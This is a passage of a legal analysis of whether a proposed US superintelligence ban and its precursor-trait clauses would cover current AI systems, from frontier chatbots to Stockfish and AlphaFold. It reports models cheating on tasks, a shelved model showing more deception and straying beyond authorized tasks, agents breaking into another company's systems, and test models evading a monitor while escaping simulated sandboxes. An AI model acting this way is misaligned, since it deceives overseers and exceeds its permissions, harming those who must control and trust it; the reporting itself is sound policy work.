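AI has settled some mathematical questions that no mathematician could. On October 26, OpenAI released an AI-made refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that a basic type of logic problem takes exponential time to solve. Many researchers had relied on the hypothesis, and The New York Times explained the refutation in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking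 wine in my kitchen* (2026). This statement about the limits of efficient calculation had been an open problem since the late 1970s. On December 4, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that the disproof came from an internal model.

These results settle the question for only one of the ten domains on the list. A system that outperforms every living mathematician is credited with one domain, the same as a system slightly better than the median adult at school algebra.

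Some of the results also come from models that the public can't use. Anthropic credited the core of its own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to an internal Claude model working without human input. The strongest candidates for superintelligence under the bill may therefore be unreleased models rather than the one in ChatGPT. Keeping a model private wouldn't do much to help a company avoid the bill, which bans building superintelligence as well as deploying it, and whose precursor ban covers internal use.

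AI agents also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Most adults can't program, so agents again far outperform the median adult. Programming isn't one of the ten domains, though a long software task draws on several of them, including reasoning and working memory. A regulator who used a list of occupational skills would probably count programming separately.

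### Where the models fall short

To exceed the median adult in most of the ten domains, a model must do so in at least six. The leading models almost certainly do in four: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and on-the-spot reasoning. In 2025, GPT-5 scored between 7 and 10 points in each of these, on a scale where 10 stands for an unusually well-educated adult. Recalling facts is probably a fifth, if the model may use a search engine. The sixth would have to be vision, hearing, working memory, speed or long-term memory storage, where GPT-5 was much weaker. Newer models have probably passed the median adult in at least one of these, but there is less evidence for that than for their knowledge or mathematics.

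In tests from the second half of 2026, the models did clearly worse than specialists. In October, the independent tester Artificial Analysis reported in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 68 percent on HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from the makers of *Humanity's Last Exam*. The model therefore did worse on about 320 questions than the experts who wrote them. The gap is wider in open-ended research. In Epoch AI's October test, the better of the two models that had not seen a recent training method developed by people achieved only 15 percent of that method's gain.

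However, these failures do little to keep a model outside the first prong if "human" means the median adult, who couldn't answer the exam questions or invent a training method either. They matter a great deal if "human" means a specialist, because the leading models would clearly outperform specialists in mathematics and perhaps in general knowledge, but probably not in six domains. A company defending its model would therefore need to establish that "human" means a specialist before these failures could help its case.

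Under either baseline, it would help to have evidence of how well models do things ordinary people do well, such as learning a job over several months or remembering what a colleague said last week. Exams of a few thousand short questions don't measure these abilities, so a model can score 74 percent on the hardest available exam and still be worse than a new office assistant at learning how a particular office works.

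On the second prong, the most recent evidence is more worrying than the expert assessment from February, but still far from proof. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that it had told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, closed environments meant to contain them. Recent models were more likely than earlier ones to evade a monitor that saw only their actions. Escaping a weak sandbox unnoticed would be an early step in taking power, and the later steps would meet much more resistance. A prosecutor could not use these results to show that Astra, Fable or Gemini was able to disempower humanity.

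### Traits of the three leading models

The precursor ban is a much greater threat to these models, because one trait is enough.

Hacking ability is the strongest reason to think the act would cover Astra. OpenAI could no longer rule out "critical" hacking ability in one of its models, and OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July. Astra is newer than those agents, so it would lack the trait only if it were worse at hacking than its predecessors. That could happen if OpenAI had deliberately removed the ability, but companies have found this hard to do without also making the model worse at programming.

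The strongest argument that the Act covers Fable 5.2 concerns AI research. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, is the best available evidence that any company's models "greatly accelerate" AI research, though a prosecutor would still have to link that speedup to Fable. Anthropic's models are also very good at finding security flaws. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) that the company's public ledger of AI-found flaws included 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that it had reported to the software's maintainers. Breaking into a system also requires exploiting a flaw, but finding one is usually harder.

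There is less direct evidence about Gemini 4 Neon. Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) found that Neon performed about as well as Fable 5.2 as a coding agent, at about half the cost per task. If Fable accelerates research mainly by writing code and running experiments, Neon could presumably do the same. This is an inference from a benchmark, so Neon's verdict in the table is slightly less certain.

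The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan published in December, found that all three models also cheat on some tasks. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. Cheating isn't always deception, since a model may take a forbidden shortcut openly. But if a tenth of Astra's cheating involved misleading someone, and the same rates held in ordinary use, a million tasks would produce about 800 deceptions. A ban on systems that "display" deception would then cover even Astra, which cheated least, unless the bill set a minimum rate.

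The companies' precautions are also relevant to weapons uplift. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Two months later, OpenAI took a similar precaution against biological and chemical risks with its ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence of such an ability. Today's models are far more capable. These decisions are good evidence that the companies take the possibility seriously, but a company's inability to rule out a risk falls well short of the proof required in a criminal trial.

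OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT doesn't display those traits because it refuses to help with hacking or weapons. The argument might work if "system" means the whole product, including its filters. But it wouldn't protect OpenAI, because the company also has the model without the filters, and the precursor ban covers possession and internal use.

### An open-weight model and a small chatbot

Kimi K3.1 Pro has the most clearly documented trait of the seven systems. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training data to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, still more than twice the previous Kimi model's 33 percent.

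According to the September 3 summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a company could repair a model and keep it. Kimi shows how incomplete such a repair can be. It also shows why the trait needs a threshold, because a developer can't tell from the reported wording whether a score of 81, 33 or 5 percent on a hacking test would be low enough.

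Moonshot published the model's parameters on November 4, and in early December it led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. Its training compute is harder to judge. An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2, used 32 billion parameters for each token and learned from 15.5 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 operations

K3.1 Pro would have crossed the bill's compute threshold if its training took about 3.4 times as much computation as the older model's, which is plausible given that it is more than a year newer. But the threshold would matter little in practice, because Moonshot is in China and American courts presume that a federal law applies only to conduct inside the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise. The ban would mainly affect Americans who download the model or rent out access to it.

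Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, or 7 percent of the threshold. It runs on a good laptop, and few people would consider it dangerous, but the summary's wording might cover it. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, reported that people without special training scored 34.5 percent. Meta reported 69.4 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. A prosecutor could argue from these scores alone that the model is covered, because 57 subjects are "a broad range of domains or tasks."

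The defense could point out that the exam mostly tests knowledge, which is one domain of mental ability, and that the model can't see or hear and doesn't remember yesterday's conversation. The model would also lose to the median adult at many tasks that take more than a few steps. These points should be enough under the introduced text, which requires most domains, but under the summary they would be strong without being conclusive.

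A small chatbot could still be illegal if the deception trait covered any false belief that a system causes. In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, judges mistook ELIZA for the human 23 percent of the time. ELIZA is a simple chat program from the 1960s that mostly turned people's statements back into questions. If a program this simple has a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, the trait is useless for identifying dangerous systems, so a court would have good reason to read it more narrowly.

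### A chess engine and a protein predictor

The chess engine Stockfish plays far better than any human, but it does nothing else, so it fails both versions of the first prong. It also doesn't appear to have any of the six traits. For example, it has no reason to bluff, because both players can see the whole board. On any sensible reading, the bill would not cover it.

AlphaFold 2 is also superhuman at a single task. Its developers trained it for about 11 days on 128 processor cores. Each core could do at most about 6 × 10^13 operations per second, so the training used at most about 7.5 × 10^21 operations, less than a thousandth of the threshold.

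The difficulty is weapons uplift. A predictor like AlphaFold can't design a toxin, but it can help a designer judge which attempts are worth making. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign 72 proteins of concern, including toxins. They used structure predictions to judge which new versions would probably keep the original's shape, and found that many could get past the software DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. The team made none of the toxins and worked with suppliers to improve the software.

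Whether that counts as "uplift" depends on how much help is required. AlphaFold helps much less than the design tools do, and biologists use the same predictions to develop medicines. According to Roll Call, Casar was excited about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs." Banning AlphaFold would work against that hope, so the sponsors presumably don't intend it. They could make this clear by requiring *substantial* uplift to someone who couldn't otherwise succeed.

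### What the sponsors and critics say about scope

Casar is right that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, since Llama 3.1 8B, Stockfish and AlphaFold 2 are all below the compute threshold. The leading models, including those behind ChatGPT, are almost certainly above it, and a part of the bill other than the pause would make them illegal.

The sponsors have described superintelligence in ways that would exclude today's models more clearly than the bill's text does. On the day of the announcement, Sanders wrote on X, in a post quoted by Axios, that the ban was on "an artificial mind smarter than any human" that could operate independently beyond human control. Astra would not fit that description because it is worse than many specialists in their own fields. The text sets a lower standard for intelligence and doesn't require independence.

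In remarks transcribed in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar called superintelligence AI that "goes beyond human capabilities to control it or turn it off," a description that doesn't mention intelligence. OpenAI can turn Astra off by shutting down the servers that run it. Nobody can turn off every copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, though each owner can turn off their own. If the test were whether a model can be turned off, the leading American products would be less likely to be covered than a weaker model that anyone can download. But Casar said in the same remarks that companies were admitting "almost every few days" that models had escaped control or defied orders. It is unclear from this whether he thinks any existing system is already superintelligent.

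In the September 3 announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, Casar contrasted today's models with "the first version of ChatGPT." That version came out in November 2022, about four months before OpenAI released GPT-4, the first model known to have exceeded 10^25 operations. The contrast suggests that Casar is concerned about later models, including those now in ChatGPT, rather than chatbots in general.

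OpenAI has made claims that a prosecutor could use. The clearest is the suggestion by Greg Brockman, its president, that GPT-6 Astra might qualify as AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." A system that met this definition would come very close to exceeding humans in "most domains or tasks." The comparison isn't exact, because economically valuable work is only part of the mental work people do. Brockman's remark was also tentative, and he may have meant AGI more loosely. It would be weak evidence of what Astra can do, but much better evidence that OpenAI's leaders knew the model might be covered, which is central to proving recklessness.

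Del Schlangen's article in Reason gives the most direct argument that the bill would outlaw current frontier AI. Schlangen accepts that people could debate whether METR's findings amount to "greatly" accelerating research, but points out that the word "automate" has no such qualifier, so a model that automates research would be illegal even if it sped the work up only slightly. Schlangen reads the grammar correctly, but the argument works only if "automate" includes doing part of the work, since people still choose the direction of research at every leading company. Schlangen's conclusion is stronger for the hacking trait, where a prosecutor could rely on test scores and actual break-ins.

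Two other critics object to the bill more broadly. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that favors light regulation of technology, opposes the ban. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI wants a more measured approach. The day before the sponsors' announcement, he called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. Such a deal would need criteria that inspectors can check, and the bill's two prongs would work poorly for that.

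### What would happen to a product already in use

OpenAI said in September that 1.2 billion people use its products every week, so the treatment of existing systems may matter more to the public than the definition. Neither the sponsors' summary nor press reports mention an exemption for systems already in use, and they probably would have mentioned such a major feature. The summary also includes a plan for supervising the destruction of superintelligence, which suggests that existing systems would not be exempt.

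The Constitution bars Congress from making an act criminal after someone has done it, so the government couldn't jail anyone for having trained OpenAI's Astra before the bill became law. Whether it could punish the company for what it did with the finished model afterward depends on which actions the bill prohibits.

According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, nobody may "develop or deploy" superintelligence. "Deploy" could mean launching a system or operating it. If it means launching, OpenAI could keep an existing model that met the definition in ChatGPT but couldn't introduce a new one. If it means operating, OpenAI would have to remove the existing model too. Ordinary usage allows both readings, since an army deploys troops when it sends them and the troops remain deployed until they come home. The precursor ban favors reading "deploy" as operating, because it refers to *internal*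 deployment, and a company may use its own model internally without anything like a launch.

Whether a system was built before the ban hardly matters if it has a precursor trait, because the ban also covers possession. The Supreme Court has allowed laws against keeping things that people acquired legally. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), a Georgia man had bought liquor for his own use before the state made possessing it a crime. The Court upheld the seizure of his liquor because the law punished keeping it after the ban, not buying it earlier. OpenAI would be in the same position if it kept Astra's parameters after the ban, even with ChatGPT switched off.

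The company would also have to consider models it never released. According to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. Withholding the model wouldn't be enough under a possession ban. The company would also have to delete it, including any copy that safety researchers wanted to study.

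When Congress bans things people already own, it usually exempts existing owners or gives them time to comply. The 1986 ban on new machine guns for civilians exempted those that people already legally possessed. When the federal firearms bureau banned bump stocks in 2018, it gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in. The 2024 law against TikTok gave its Chinese owner 270 days to sell the app. The owner didn't sell, and TikTok briefly shut down for about 170 million American users in January 2025 before President Trump delayed enforcement.

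The TikTok case, the closest precedent for ChatGPT, shows that Congress can shut down a very popular service and that a president can then decline to enforce the law. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores for almost a month, until the attorney general assured them in writing that they wouldn't face penalties. OpenAI's suppliers would probably be at least as cautious, because people could go to prison for violating the AI bill, whereas the penalties in the TikTok law were fines for companies.

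Several groups besides OpenAI could be breaking the law on the first day:

| Who | What they do | Likely position under the precursor ban |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies | Store and run the model for OpenAI | Probably possess it, and perhaps deploy it |
| Businesses with products built on the model | Send it requests from their own apps | Perhaps deploy it |
| Owners of a downloaded open-weight model | Keep the parameters on their own computers | Possess it |
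| People who use ChatGPT | Send messages and read the answers | Neither possess nor deploy it |
| Paying subscribers | Help pay for the service | "Fund" it only on a very literal reading |

A court would probably not treat a monthly subscription as funding a banned system, because the word appears alongside "develop" and "possess" and more naturally describes what investors do. But subscribers do pay for the model, and the reported wording doesn't exclude them, though a sentence exempting ordinary customers would settle the question.

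ChatGPT would be in a much better position if a court decided that the leading models had none of the six traits and weren't superintelligence. Press accounts describe the pause as a halt to *development*, so OpenAI could apparently keep running its existing models. Stan reports that any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter, so OpenAI would need one once the department was working. Existing models might also need approval. Cappelletti says companies must get approval before deployment, so this again depends on whether a system already in service is deployed once or every day.

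If the leading models are illegal, OpenAI's obvious response would be to put a weaker one in ChatGPT, but it would have to be much weaker. Artificial Analysis reported in November that GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, matched the overall benchmark score of September's GPT-6 Astra at about 15 percent of the cost per task. Sol is therefore about as capable as Astra, which Brockman thought might be AGI, and moving users to it would save money but do little to satisfy a law based on ability. To be reasonably safe from the ban, OpenAI would need a model with little skill at hacking, biology or AI research. Such a chatbot could still draft letters and explain homework, but it would be much worse at programming, which overlaps heavily with hacking and AI research.
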